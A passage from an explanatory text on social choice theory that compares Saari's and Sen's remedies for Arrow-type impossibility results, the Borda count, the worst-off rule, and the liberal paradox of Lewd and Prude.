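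In 2008 they proved a counterpart of Sen's theorem. If two people or groups each have the right to settle a proposition, and the propositions are suitably connected, respecting both rights and unanimous judgments can lead to inconsistency. The hospital committee and its experts were in this position. As in Sen's theorem, the proof does not require the rule to decide each proposition separately.

### Where the remedies differ

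Barberà's theorem and the results on judgment aggregation show which requirements conflict, but not which one to give up. Saari and Sen do recommend which one to give up, and their recommendations differ, although both think that Arrow's conditions exclude useful information.

In the earlier example, Peter and Paul can divide the 100 units in 101 ways, using whole units. A division that gives Peter 30 units is better for him than 30 others and better for Paul than 70, so its Borda score is 100. Every other division also scores 100, because the two rankings are exact opposites. The Borda count uses the full rankings, as Saari recommends, yet it ranks an equal division no higher than giving everything to Peter. If utilities are comparable and the two men benefit equally from equal amounts, the worst-off rule chooses 50 units each.

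The worst-off rule also casts doubt on Saari's view that a rule must connect different pairs to avoid cycles. The worst-off rule settles each pair separately, yet it produces no cycles because a state's lowest utility is the same whichever state it is compared with.

On the liberal paradox, the proposals lead to different results even for the single copy of the novel.

| Remedy | What happens to the two rights | Result |
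|---|---|---|
| Saari's modified Pareto condition | Both stand | Lewd reads |
| Saari and Petron's restriction | Both lapse | Lewd does not read, but the rights and weak Pareto don't settle whether Prude does |
| Sen's proposal of 1976, if either man asks society to ignore his preference about the other's reading | Both stand | Lewd reads |

Saari's condition and Sen's proposal give the same result here only because one of the men is willing to have his preference ignored. If neither man is willing, Saari's condition still lets Lewd read, because it stops weak Pareto from applying to any pair in the example. Under Sen's proposal, the men's shared preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading still counts, so the conflict remains.
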